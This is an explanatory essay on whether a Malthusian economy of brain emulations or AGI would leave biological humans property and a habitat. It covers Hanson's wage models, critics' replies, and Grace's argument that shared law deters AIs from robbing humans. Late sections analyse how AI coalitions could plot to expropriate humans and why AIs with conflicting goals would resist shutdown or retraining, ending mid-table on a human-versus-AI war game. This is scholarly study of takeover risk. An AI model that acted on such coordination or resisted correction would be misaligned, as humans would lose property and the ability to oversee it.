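# Whether a Malthusian Economy of Brain Emulations Would Leave Biological Humans a Habitat

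## How cheap copies of workers push wages to subsistence

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the signalling of one person's brain and so behaves as that person would. To make one, a laboratory would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, model how each type of cell responds to its inputs, and run the model on a computer. Given artificial eyes, ears and hands, or a virtual office to work in, the em could talk with people and do a job. Nobody has built a human em. The idea interests economists because software is easy to copy, so anyone with enough hardware could make a million copies of one trained engineer.

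If copies of brain emulations compete for jobs, wages may fall to the cost of running a copy, which may be far less than a human spends on food and housing. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked through the economics in *If Uploads Come First*, which calls emulations "uploads". He still expects biological humans to live well, as owners of capital. His critics doubt that the ownership would last, or that a planet run for software would stay fit for people to live on.

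An economy is Malthusian when population grows until income per head falls to subsistence. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to that level whenever population can grow faster than output. Hanson (2016) points out in *The Age of Em*, his book about an em economy, that most humans before the industrial era, and almost all animals ever, lived under these conditions. The prediction has failed for the last two centuries. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book for Econlib, calls the model a "colossal failure" for biological people but accepts that it would apply once minds can be copied like software.

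A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, and in modern times output has grown faster than the number of people. An em needs no upbringing, so em numbers can grow as fast as factories make computers, and the supply of labour can expand as quickly as the supply of trucks or machine tools. Hanson estimates that an em economy would double in size every few weeks, based on how long present-day factories would need to reproduce their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates.

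### Copying until the wage reaches its floor

Hanson's 1994 derivation begins with an upload who works as a contract lawyer and does not care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her painting, her spouse and her job, and the copy would get none of them. Hanson thinks she can reasonably agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. For that, the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living.

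A copy can start out in debt. If lawyers earn well above the minimum, a lender can advance the copy the price of its own computer and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. So a lawyer without savings can multiply if she finds a creditor. She may like a copy's company and dislike its competition, but there is still some income at which she will agree to make another. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage, and she keeps copying until the wage falls to that income.

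Most uploads may refuse to reason this way, but wages still fall if a few accept the argument and there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. The wage in the trade then drops to about the lowest that any one capable upload will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than before, and copies of one woman make up a large part of the profession. Trades in which no upload is trained are hardly safer, because a lender can profit by financing a copy to learn the job whenever the wage exceeds that upload's minimum by more than the cost of training.

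Selection then lowers the wage floor itself. Hanson distinguishes two limits at which wages could stop falling. At the values limit, hardly any capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. At the subsistence limit, a further cut in living standards would reduce output so much that the worker could not pay even for the reduced standard. With people's current values, wages would stop falling early, at the values limit, because few productive people would agree to work for bare subsistence. But uploads who accept low pay make more copies, and copies inherit their original's values far more reliably than children inherit their parents'. Lenders speed this up by seeking out the most willing candidates, who are the most likely to repay.

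Competition among uploads preserves spending that makes a worker more productive and eliminates tastes that cost more than they return. An upload who copied herself just because she enjoyed it, for example, would run out of money. Hanson therefore does not conclude that uploads become as poor as possible.

He also lists things that would slow the fall in wages. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A profession full of near-identical people might run short of ideas, and new workers learn most jobs from colleagues, which takes time. These would only delay the fall, but legal limits on copying might keep wages up permanently if every jurisdiction enforced them.

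### What a worker costs to run

Hanson gave the resulting wage as a sum of costs in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. In symbols:

w = h + e + T/n + x

Here h is the rent on enough hardware for an em brain, e is the cost of energy and cooling, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and x is the extra payoff needed to get a second productive em to compete.

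The last two terms shrink with scale. A training course that costs a million dollars adds only one dollar to the price of each worker when a million copies share it. The extra payoff x matters while one clan (all the em copies descended from one original human) is the only good supplier in its trade, and it falls as more people are scanned. Hanson estimates that by the time about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its utilities. The factor of four is a judgement, because there is no em labour market to measure. Premiums for talent mostly vanish too, because the most gifted em is as easy to copy as any other.

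A calculation with invented prices shows roughly how low an em's wage could be. In 1994 Hanson estimated that a mind on nanomechanical computers, which exist only as designs, might draw about 16 watts while running some 260 times faster than a human brain. Ignoring the speed, an em drawing 16 watts uses about 140 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $14 at ten cents each. If cooling costs another $14, and hardware rent equals energy and cooling combined, a ratio Hanson uses in the book, the total is $56. A dollar for training brings it to $57. Multiplying by four, the top of his range, gives an annual wage of $228.

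A human who lives on $3 a day needs $1,095 a year. If she produces as much per hour as the em, she earns about a fifth of that. If the em does think 260 times faster, she earns less than a dollar a year.

On present hardware, an emulation would cost far more to run than a human worker costs to hire. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed for a simplified model of a mouse neuron at 15 to 30 kilobytes, and the memory of a leading graphics processor at 288 gigabytes. At the same memory per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would fill roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of those processors. If each draws a kilowatt, the electricity alone would cost $4 million to $8 million a year. That bill would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 80 to match the pay of a lawyer on $100,000, and by a factor of several thousand to undercut the woman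 on $3 a day. The wage argument is therefore about a world in which computing is far cheaper, and the formula doesn't predict when that will happen.

### Why machines raised wages first

For two centuries machines have taken over one task after another, and wages have risen. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model that fits this record and still predicts a collapse. Output Y depends on labour L, ordinary computers M, all other capital K and a general level of technology A:

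Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. An ordinary computer makes human workers more productive, whereas a machine worker adds to the number of workers.

Competition pays each worker the output that one more worker would add, which is αY/L. At first computers are too expensive for anyone to build machine workers. U is zero, and the wage rises in step with output per person. Computers get cheaper all the while, and eventually a dollar spent on a machine worker earns as much as a dollar spent on an ordinary computer. Investors then put money into both and shift it about until the returns are equal. That ties the wage to the price of computers:

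w = (I − g) · P

P is the price of a computer, I is the interest rate, and g is the growth rate of P, which is negative while prices fall. If I and g stay constant, the wage falls at the same rate as P, so wages halve every two years if computer prices do.

Meanwhile, the economy booms. Hanson picks deliberately cautious values. He sets the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, and assumes that the human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. Output then grows 4.3% a year without machine workers and 45% a year with them, which cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months.

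In that simple version, machines become able to do every job at the same moment. A second version makes the change gradual. It ranks jobs by the advantage humans have over computers, with computers doing the jobs below a moving border and humans doing those above it. Each job done well raises the value of all the others, so a computer that takes one job helps the people who do the rest. The human wage equals a computer's earnings multiplied by the human advantage at the border. Suppose this advantage is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th. With computer prices halving every two years and output per human growing 22% a year, Hanson finds that machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. Over those years a computer's earnings fall to a quarter of their starting level and the border advantage triples, so the human wage falls to about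 three quarters of its starting level. Wages could keep rising if the human advantage grew without limit, and fast enough, towards the top of the ranking.

Human wages could also stay above subsistence if owners of capital place a special value on services that only a human can give, such as being waited on by a real person. Human labour would then keep a share of output, and its wage would rise with the economy again. In the numerical example, an exclusively human share of 0.05 lengthens the new doubling time from 18 months to 27, so growth remains fast. How much this helps depends on who the owners are. If it is mainly humans who value human service, demand for it will shrink relative to the whole economy as the human share of wealth falls.

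The model leaves out depreciation and the time it takes to build new machines. Hanson also cited his own projection of historical trends, whose median estimate was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That has not happened. The failed projection counts against his timing more than against the predicted sequence of wages rising and then falling, which follows from cheap computers and the assumption that a machine can completely replace a worker.

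### Scarce land, and the same argument for AI

The algebra does not require the machine worker to be a copy of a human. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including tasks not yet invented. One of the two ways he thinks wages could crash is that, in the short run, AGI workers may multiply faster than the railways, factories and roads that make labour productive. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, and nobody could double the American rail network that fast. But AGI could also speed up construction and invention, so he thinks it plausible that wages will hold or rise for many years.

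Barnett's long-run argument depends on land being fixed. Output can be written as A · L^a · K^b · W^c, where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital, W is land or any other input that investment cannot enlarge, and the exponents add up to one. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of N while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by N^(−c). Only better technology can make up the loss. Barnett argues that technology has physical limits, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, population growth pushes wages down, as it did when farmland was the scarce input.

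The size of this effect depends on c. If c is 0.1, for example, a hundredfold increase in labour and capital cuts the wage by 37%, and a 58% gain in productivity cancels the cut. Without technological progress, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut the wage by nine tenths. That is a remote prospect at present growth rates, but an economy that doubled every month would get there in under three years if it had enough energy.

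In an economy of humans alone, starvation would stop wages from falling further, because a shrinking workforce pushes them back up. With AGI, the floor on wages becomes the energy cost of running an AGI worker, which may be well below what a human needs to live. Barnett offers a guess of roughly one in three that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

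He also answers economists' usual reassurance, comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by trading even when one is better at everything, provided that each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. The principle shows that humans could always find paid work, but it sets no minimum on the pay, so a human could have a job, gain from the trade and still be unable to buy enough food.

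Critics object to treating AI as labour. Power looms and freight trains also did the work of people, yet economists count them as capital, and more capital has meant higher wages. The critics say AI will reach some jobs late, especially those that require manual work, a licence or near-perfect reliability. In the meantime, they argue, people can move up to directing machines, then to running firms staffed by machines, and finally to owning them. They add that a civilisation that had reached the limits of technology would be so rich that wages would hardly matter.

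The first objection is weaker than it seems. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, agrees that AI agents are not labour and describes them as a technology that converts computing capital into units of cognitive labour. On that account, the market for computing anchors the wage, much as hardware rent does in Hanson's formula. A person who drafts a contract cannot charge much more than the price of the computing that would draft it equally well. Looms and trains raised wages because they still needed people to work alongside them. The critics have good reasons to expect AI to do the same for some years, but those reasons weaken as AI approaches the full substitute for human workers that Barnett has in mind.

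There is less disagreement about wealth than the tone of the exchange suggests. Barnett's claim is only about wages, and he expects that people could live comfortably on dividends, welfare payments or charity. A very rich world could certainly feed everyone, but wage equations don't determine who would receive the food or what would entitle them to it.

### Emulations today, and workers that copy no one

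Emulation research is a long way from copying a human worker. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest complete wiring map of a brain, which covers the roughly 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It says that modelling a human brain remains out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues report that about one cubic millimetre of human brain has been mapped, 0.00007% of the whole, and estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fly, and showed it moving about in a virtual world. (Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* says Hanson is one of the company's advisers.) Two weeks later a group at the University of Washington made a virtual fly walk using the wiring of a worm, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’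 raises questions about connectome models*. A convincing walk is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy, and Eon's head of engineering conceded that the model was not a full copy of a fly.

AI workers may well arrive before ems. Hanson expected the reverse, with other kinds of AI less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Most of the wage argument applies in either order. AI workers also multiply as fast as hardware, their makers also spread the cost of training over every copy, and the rent and power for the hardware still set the price they compete at. But a developer doesn't need to find a willing lawyer, so the wage can fall to running cost without the slow selection of people who consent to work for little. Some of the reasons for expecting ems to respect human property also depend on their likeness to humans, since an em remembers a human childhood and may have living relatives.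 Those reasons don't apply to an AI trained from scratch.

### What people would need instead of a wage

Whether ems or AIs undercut human workers, their wage covers hardware, energy and cooling. Humans need more: land to live on and farm, air with enough oxygen and little poison, fresh water (most of it for crops), and temperatures that they and their crops can tolerate year after year. They also need some 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories of food a day, which is equivalent to 100 to 120 watts, or six to eight times what the em in the illustration draws.

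A person with money can buy some of this, such as a house, a field or a delivery of grain. But nobody can buy a private climate, because the air and weather depend on what everyone else on the planet does, including workers who may have no use for either.

Hanson told io9 that most humans would need assets other than their ability to work, such as stocks, bonds, real estate or patents, and that those without any "may or may not" get charity from other humans. People who cannot earn a living would also need somewhere to live.

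## The view that humans would live as wealthy owners

Humans will own all the property on Earth when the first em starts work, and Hanson expects them to retire on it. In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, Hanson argues that humans as a group could keep substantial wealth after the em economy arose because they had owned everything it arose from. He compares them to today's pensioners, whom younger people rarely rob because of laws and social ties that he thinks could carry over to ems.

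The owners' income would come from the ems. An em on a subsistence wage spends nearly all of it on hardware, energy, cooling and a building to house the hardware, so the owners of those things receive most of its wage. If the em borrowed to buy its computer, it also pays interest to a lender. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger fraction of world income than they do now, which would leave a smaller fraction for capital, but ems living at subsistence would pass most of their wages on to landlords, utilities and lenders.

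Hanson argued in 1994 that uploads would raise the total market value of all assets. They would destroy much of the value of ordinary people's training and ability to work, but their own earning power and the increased value of land and company stock would more than make up for that loss. Most people who are not uploads would gain more from their investments than they lost in wages, so they could stop working and still get richer. This assumes that most of them hold similar mixes of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and that a large enough part of upload wages goes to repay those loans.

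Ordinarily, saving on this scale would drive down the return on savings. The economist Philip Trammell illustrates this with hammers, since a third hammer adds little while people have only two hands. Copyable workers remove that limit, because an investor can pay for more hands along with the hammers. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell finds that almost any economic model predicts much higher output once machines can produce everything people consume, with a much smaller fraction of it paid as wages. He counts the machines as capital, whereas Hanson's ems draw wages, so their predictions about the wage fraction don't really conflict. Trammell thinks human wages could rise or fall, but he guesses that either way most people would eventually live on interest from investments, even small ones, or on redistribution.

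### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

Hanson predicts that the human share of wealth will fall while total human wealth rises fast. He gives no growth rate for human wealth, so the second of the two rates used here is invented. Let the economy, and the world's wealth with it, double every month, which is the pace he assumes through most of the book. Let human wealth double every 1.25 months. After t months:

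economy = 2^t, human wealth = 2^(0.8t), human share = 2^(−0.2t)

Each is a multiple of its starting value.

| Months | Economy | Human wealth | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 776 | 19% |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 602,000 | 3.6% |

A $10,000 investment in a fund that grows at the human rate is worth about $7.8 million after a year, while the human share of the world's wealth falls to less than a fifth of what it was.

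Human wealth would probably grow more slowly than the economy, because humans would spend part of their returns. Em clans would invest too, and could hold large stakes in the firms where their members work. Selection also favours the lineages whose investments, including investments in new copies, earn the most over the long run. Hanson wrote in 1994 that those who didn't want to be copied many times should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

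Living slowly would give humans one advantage as savers. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so a month feels to it like 83 years, and an economy that doubles every month seems to it to grow by about 0.8% a year. An em may well prefer to spend its money rather than wait a subjective lifetime for it to double, while a human would have to wait only a month. Hanson wrote in 1994 that if interest rates rise with the speed of uploads, slower people will be much more tempted to save.

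All of this depends on the doubling time, and Caplan thinks Hanson's figure is absurd. He argues that growth could be slowed by zoning alone, by shortages of natural resources and good locations, or by any crucial job that ems do badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In his Econlib rejoinder, he adds that faster growth runs into more obstacles, and that one in a million is a generous probability for monthly doubling even if ems arrive. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that somebody could have said the same before farming or industry. He also thinks that a city or nation would have a strong motive to clear the obstacles if doing so might let it quickly dominate the world.

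Past transitions show that growth can jump, but there have been only three, which is very little to extrapolate from. The introduction to *The Age of Em* itself describes the forecasts drawn from past eras as "clearly fantastic predictions" that rest on a few poorly understood data points. The other support for the estimate, the time a factory needs to reproduce its own mass, leaves out most of what Caplan lists.

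The growth rate also determines how much a person must own to retire. If prices stay as they are, which they may not, the woman who lives on $3 a day could cover her costs indefinitely with about $165 in the fund at the rates in the table. If the economy instead doubled every 7.5 years, half the present doubling time of 15 years, and human wealth again took a quarter longer to double, she would need about $14,800. Slower growth would therefore be dangerous for people with small savings if ems still undercut their wages.

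### A few hot cities, and the rest of the Earth

The retired humans would live far from where the ems work. *The Age of Em* puts many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, into a few tall, dense cities. About half of each city's volume would be computer hardware, and the other half would be pipes for cooling and transport. Large volumes of iced water would flow in, and hot air would rise from the roofs into tall clouds.

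Ems cluster largely because they run so fast. Two ems running a thousand times faster than a human would notice the time a signal takes to travel between them, so they need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Physical transport across a city seems very slow to them. Ems also gain from clustering for the same reasons people do, and they can visit colleagues without clogging the streets, so traffic doesn't limit the size of their cities as it does human ones. They also need little room. Hanson wrote in 1994 that billions of tiny uploads could live and work in a single high-rise, given enough power and cooling. They would enjoy nature but mostly visit virtual versions of it, which are cheaper and do less damage.

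Hanson said in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), an interview for an MIT research group, that this leaves the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". He expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, which would feel like millennia to a typical em, and he told Klein he does not know what would follow. He bases the estimate on the same few transitions. By his count, the world economy doubled between seven and ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras, and an economy that doubles every month would double ten times in less than a year.

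A year or two is long enough for land to run short. Suppose that em cities cover 100 square kilometres when monthly doubling begins, and that the land they use grows in step with output. After a year they cover about 410,000 square kilometres, somewhat more than Japan. During the 21st month they need more than all the land on Earth. Ems could build upwards and use better hardware, but a tenfold gain in output per square kilometre delays that point by little more than three months. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply to Caplan calculates from world cement production that within about two years of monthly doubling, industry could surround the Sun with solar collectors. The reader concludes that ems would cover most of the Earth as well.

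Hanson's ems can't relieve the pressure by moving to other planets, because they run so fast that the journey would take far too long for them. The crowding he describes is therefore a good reason to expect most land to stay free at first, but a weak one after 18 months of the growth he predicts. Humans would keep the land longer if growth were slower. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's post, quotes a later forecast in which Hanson has the economy doubling "every few months or faster" after a transition of about a decade. If it doubled every three months, the same cities would take about five years to run out of land.

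### What people would have to own beforehand

Most people's largest asset is their ability to earn a wage, and ems would make it nearly worthless. Hanson has advised people since 1994 to diversify away from it.

In 1994 he suggested that financial firms let people with little to invest trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. People would have to do this early, since an investor who expects ems within a few years won't pay much for a claim on a human's wages. He told Klein that the change could be complete within five years of its start, so people should get assets or insurance well before clear signs of it appear. He also wrote that anyone who can't diversify should consider saving more.

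The plan requires working institutions as well as individual prudence. Lenders have to recover their money from uploads, which requires competition among uploads and laws that don't restrict investors too much. For example, the law would have to let lenders refuse anyone whose fellow copies have deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole copy family at once. Tax rules that encourage people to put their savings into a single house discourage diversification. Hanson predicted that many people would fail to diversify even where they could, and would later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

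He answered that politicians should tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, and give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but still faster than without uploads. He thought governments were bad at identifying who has lost and at striking such bargains. He also saw that, counted per head, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, because the uploads who pay it live near subsistence. He warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might provoke a revolt, which limits how much compensation the tax could fund.

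People who own nothing gain nothing from a rise in asset prices. The Future of Work Podcast (2016) summarized Hanson's views as saying that those without money "probably wouldn't survive", though this would depend on how each area shared its money and looked after people. That wording is the podcast's, and it is harsher than what Hanson told io9 about charity. A few people could sell the right to scan their brains, but Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans.

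Supporting everyone without property would become cheap if human wealth grew as in the table. If their food and housing cost 5% of human wealth a year at first, then after twelve months the same support, at the same prices, would cost about 0.006%. Even a few generous owners could pay for it. Trammell thinks full automation might lead to so much redistribution that incomes become more equal than they are now. His reason is that one argument for tolerating inequality, that high taxes discourage productive people from working, doesn't apply to robots. But neither he nor Hanson identifies anyone who would be obliged to pay.

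Hanson expects the gains to be uneven. By his account, the gains have spread more widely with each great transition so far. When humans first appeared, every competing subspecies died out. Many foragers later became farmers, and the gains from industry soon spread from England to its neighbours. He expects ems to reverse that trend, with most humans benefiting materially but the new society belonging to copies of a tiny fraction of them.

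### Caplan's quarrel with "marginalized"

Caplan is more optimistic than Hanson about human prosperity. The two discussed the question before the book came out, and Caplan reported in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that they agreed almost completely: wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans would consume far more because they would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. He summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist known for arguing that growing populations become richer.

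Caplan objected to the book's use of "marginalized" to describe what industry did to foragers and subsistence farmers and what ems would do to humans. If foragers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, he wrote, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ever ran a company, because they would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge. In his rejoinder he asked whether anyone feels bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars themselves. In a short assessment for Econlib, he calls the scenario "very bright" for biological humans if the ems are docile, but expects terrible things if they are psychologically like people.

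Hanson answered that he had used his audiences' words. People at his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could "for a while" own most of the em world and decide how to spend its spare resources.

The table can be used to estimate how long Caplan's comparison with majority shareholders would hold. If humans start with 90% of the world's wealth and their share halves every five months, they lose their majority after a little over four months and hold about 17% after a year. An owner with 17% of a company can be extremely rich and still lose every vote. Caplan is right that such people aren't marginalized as evicted foragers were, but humans would be "ultimately in charge" for only a small part of the em era.

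Caplan also complained that the book says little about biological humans, who he estimated take up about 2% of it. Hanson replied that very little happens to humans during the em era. Caplan called this explanation bizarre, because on Hanson's own account humans become people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to status, religion and party politics. Hanson's explanation is hard to reconcile with the end of paid work for the whole species, even in so short a time.

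### The forecast and the ratings

Caplan suspected that the lack of interest in humans reflected Hanson's values. In June 2016 he asked Hanson on Econlib to rate, from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise, the Earth as it is, the age of em as Hanson describes it, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within a year.

Hanson took the questions to be about the value of the whole future. He therefore replaced the first with a future in which no AI of any kind ever appears and humans carry on until they die out naturally, and rated that 2. He rated a future that reaches the em stage, with a decent chance of continuing further, 5, or 4.9 if biological humans die out a year later.

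Caplan wrote on Econlib that this was what he had feared. He thinks human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that no number of ems would make up for it. Hanson objected that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the future as a whole is worth a huge amount. That is true, but the ratings also imply that thirty times as much value is gained by reaching the em stage as is lost through human extinction. By those numbers, a future with ems and no humans is far better than one with humans and no AI. The underlying disagreement is about who counts morally. Caplan doubts that a simulated mind feels anything, while Hanson thinks it bizarre to make moral value depend on which atoms a creature is made of.

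Hanson's rating of 4.9 measures how bad he would find human extinction, not how likely he thinks it is, and the other numbers aren't probabilities either. In the book he presents himself as an expert on facts and not on values, and in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan* he asks readers to judge him on the scope and accuracy of his forecasts, compared with standard academic theory. That is fair, because a reader's opinion of the ratings doesn't settle whether owners of capital would get rich or whether the growth estimate is far too high.

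Hanson doesn't always separate describing an em world from advocating one. He told Klein that he wasn't advocating it, but he urged readers in a 1994 article to help speed up the technology, and his policy advice in the book includes faster progress in modelling brain cells. Caplan accuses him of presenting the scenario favourably and then, when challenged, saying that he is only describing it. Hanson's reply to Caplan is cautious at least about the fate of humans. He calls a comfortable retirement "a reasonable hope" and says he can offer few guarantees.

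## The view that shared law would protect human property

Hanson's hope that humans will have a comfortable retirement rests more on law than on goodwill. He advises people to prefer good law to shared values when they think about the robots (his term for AIs of any kind) they want to live with.

Hanson once asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid, easy to kill and lower in status than people. Experts at a workshop he attended would accept very capable robots, but thought it vital that the robots have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups forgot how people choose their neighbours. Someone who had to emigrate would want a country with cheap goods, a use for her skills and safety from thieves. She wouldn't choose one because its people were stupid and sickly, or because of how they answered a survey about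 values. If she were retiring, she would no longer need a use for her skills, but she would still care just as much about thieves.

Once robots are far more capable than people, humans will be in that retiree's position. Hanson expects humans to prosper if robots keep the peace with them under the same law that robots use among themselves. Sharing the same law is important because robots could repeal a separate law for humans with little harm to themselves.

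Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, adds that outsiders can check conduct more easily than values. She compares AIs with companies. It is hard to check whether a company gave its staff proper toilet breaks, and nearly impossible to work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. Programmers may know which values they tried to give an AI, but everyone else has to trust them. Grace limits this argument to a world in which no single agent overpowers all the others, because if one AI quickly took control of everything, its values would be what mattered.

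None of this explains why a robot that could ignore the law would obey it, but *The Age of Em* offers a motive by comparing humans with pensioners. Today's workers could take retirees' savings by force, but those savings consist of the same kinds of shares, bonds and deeds that the workers own. Hanson argues that ems who robbed human retirees would threaten the legal and financial order that ems also rely on. For example, a clan that lends money to new copies needs courts to enforce the debts. If a court can cancel a human's claim to the rent on a data centre, it might also cancel the clan's claims.

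Ems may also retire. Hanson suggested in 1994 that after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, an upload might go crazy or gradually lose the ability to learn new skills. A typical em runs fast enough to experience 300 years in less than four months. An em that expects to live on its savings has reason to want laws that protect owners who no longer work.

The comparison shows that ems would harm themselves by robbing humans, but the stolen property might still be worth more than the damage. Ems could also try to limit the damage by announcing that only biological humans will lose their property. Grace's argument bears directly on whether anyone would believe them.

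### Why a majority might keep its promise

Grace at first doubted that law could restrain creatures much more powerful than people, and later partly changed her mind. Her doubt came from a simple comparison. A powerful AI seems to gain by taking a person's property whenever

V − C > H

where V is the value of the property to the AI, C is the cost of stealing it, and H is the value of anything the person would produce with it. H becomes very small once cheap AIs outwork people, so theft soon appears to pay. But the comparison involves one AI and one human, and in a society of many AIs a thief also has to reckon with all the others.

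Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The fighting makes the group poorer overall, but it continues because the coalition that is strongest at the time gains from it. Grace describes law as a way out of this cycle, in which the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is under attack, so that any strong robber faces a much stronger opponent. By this definition, politicians who legalize stealing from one nationality are breaking the law, because they are trying to get the majority to abandon its commitment.

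Agents who together hold more than half of all power could still decide to rob the humans, but Grace thinks they would have trouble organising. The plotters would have to win over this majority before anyone warned the rest. Everyone they approached would risk punishment just for keeping quiet, and so would have a good reason to inform on them. As the plot grew, it would become easier to notice and look more dangerous to outsiders.

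The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recruits. If each recruit independently had a 1% chance of informing, a figure chosen only for illustration, a plot of three would leak about 3% of the time, a plot of 100 would leak 63% of the time, and a plot of 500 would almost always leak.

Even a plot certain to succeed might not attract a majority, because many of the robbers could be victims of the next one. After the robbery, each robber would belong to a smaller group whose members had all just seen that robbing a minority works. They would have more reason to expect others to join another attack, which would make it easier to start.

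A short calculation shows how much this fear could deter. Let humans own a fraction s of all wealth, and let the robbers divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each robber's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). If q is the chance that she later loses everything in the same way, her expected wealth is

(1 − q) / (1 − s)

times what it was before the robbery. She loses on average whenever q is greater than s. While humans own half of all wealth, robbing them pays unless she thinks she will probably be robbed in turn. At the shares in the earlier table, a 19% chance is enough to deter her after one year, and a 3.6% chance after two.

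So humans become less tempting to rob as their share of wealth shrinks. The calculation leaves out losses from fighting, which would deter robbers further, and the possibility that humans own land that ems particularly need, which would tempt them. The argument also fails for a robber who is sure she will never be a victim, because any loot is then a gain.

### Where the argument could fail

Under Grace's argument, many people could be powerless and still safe, as long as enough powerful agents uphold the law and none of them can easily organise the others against it. The argument also requires that no small group outweigh everyone else. Three agents who together had as much power as the rest of the world could plan a takeover far more easily than millions could. Clans of copies could come close to that concentration of power by acting as blocs, although Hanson thought in 1994 that some clans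 would be very loyal and others would fight constantly.

The argument also fails if a clear line marks humans as the one group that anyone can safely rob. Such a line would be a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without discussion because it stands out. If everyone expects everyone else to take sides along the line, robbers can coordinate without meeting in secret, and those who defend the victims may be the ones who get punished. The line also makes robbers less afraid of being next, because they can tell themselves that humans are a special case and that the plunder will stop there. This brings q close to zero.

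This is the weaker of Grace's conditions for humans, because biological people are about as easy to tell apart from software as any group could be. They think far more slowly than ems, and in Hanson's forecast most humans live far from the em cities. Grace would like to see a vast range of robots and human–robot mixtures, so that nobody can say exactly where one group ends.

### How much depends on kindness

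Human law may be stable partly because people care about one another. If so, its stability is poor evidence about how AIs without that feeling would behave. Grace points out that the safety of the elderly or the left-handed doesn't show that law alone protects them, since most people would refuse to rob them even if they could get away with it. Sociopaths are also weak evidence. They cheat somewhat more than others, but they live among people who mostly have a conscience, and a society made up entirely of sociopaths might behave very differently.

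Grace tests this view by looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, some foreigners, hated minorities and the dead. If law protects only those who attract sympathy, these groups should fare about as badly as they would without law. Her impression is that they do suffer, and often lose property under a pretence of justice, but still fare much better than they would without law. She says she hasn't studied the question extensively, and the historical record on disliked minorities and pensioners is mixed.

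Sympathy would probably make it harder to recruit plotters, but she doubts it explains most of the law's stability. The difficulty of keeping a plot secret and the fear of being the next victim would affect any agents who want to keep what they have. Conformity keeps people loyal to existing arrangements, but once enough of them change sides, it speeds up the defection of the rest. Ems should do better on this test than other AIs because a copy of a human brain starts with human sympathies, though selection among copies might weaken them later.

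### What happens with only two sides

Grace's argument relies on bystanders who side with the victim. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) study a game with no bystanders and only two players, humans and AIs. The AIs have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are strong enough that either side might win a war.

Under present law an AI is property. A company whose AI spends computing power on goals of its own does better to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and the government would support the company. The AI can't reach its goals if it is switched off, so it has reason to resist. Both sides also have reason to make any attack final, because an opponent who recovers can strike back. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs, with the AIs' payoff first in each cell:

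| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

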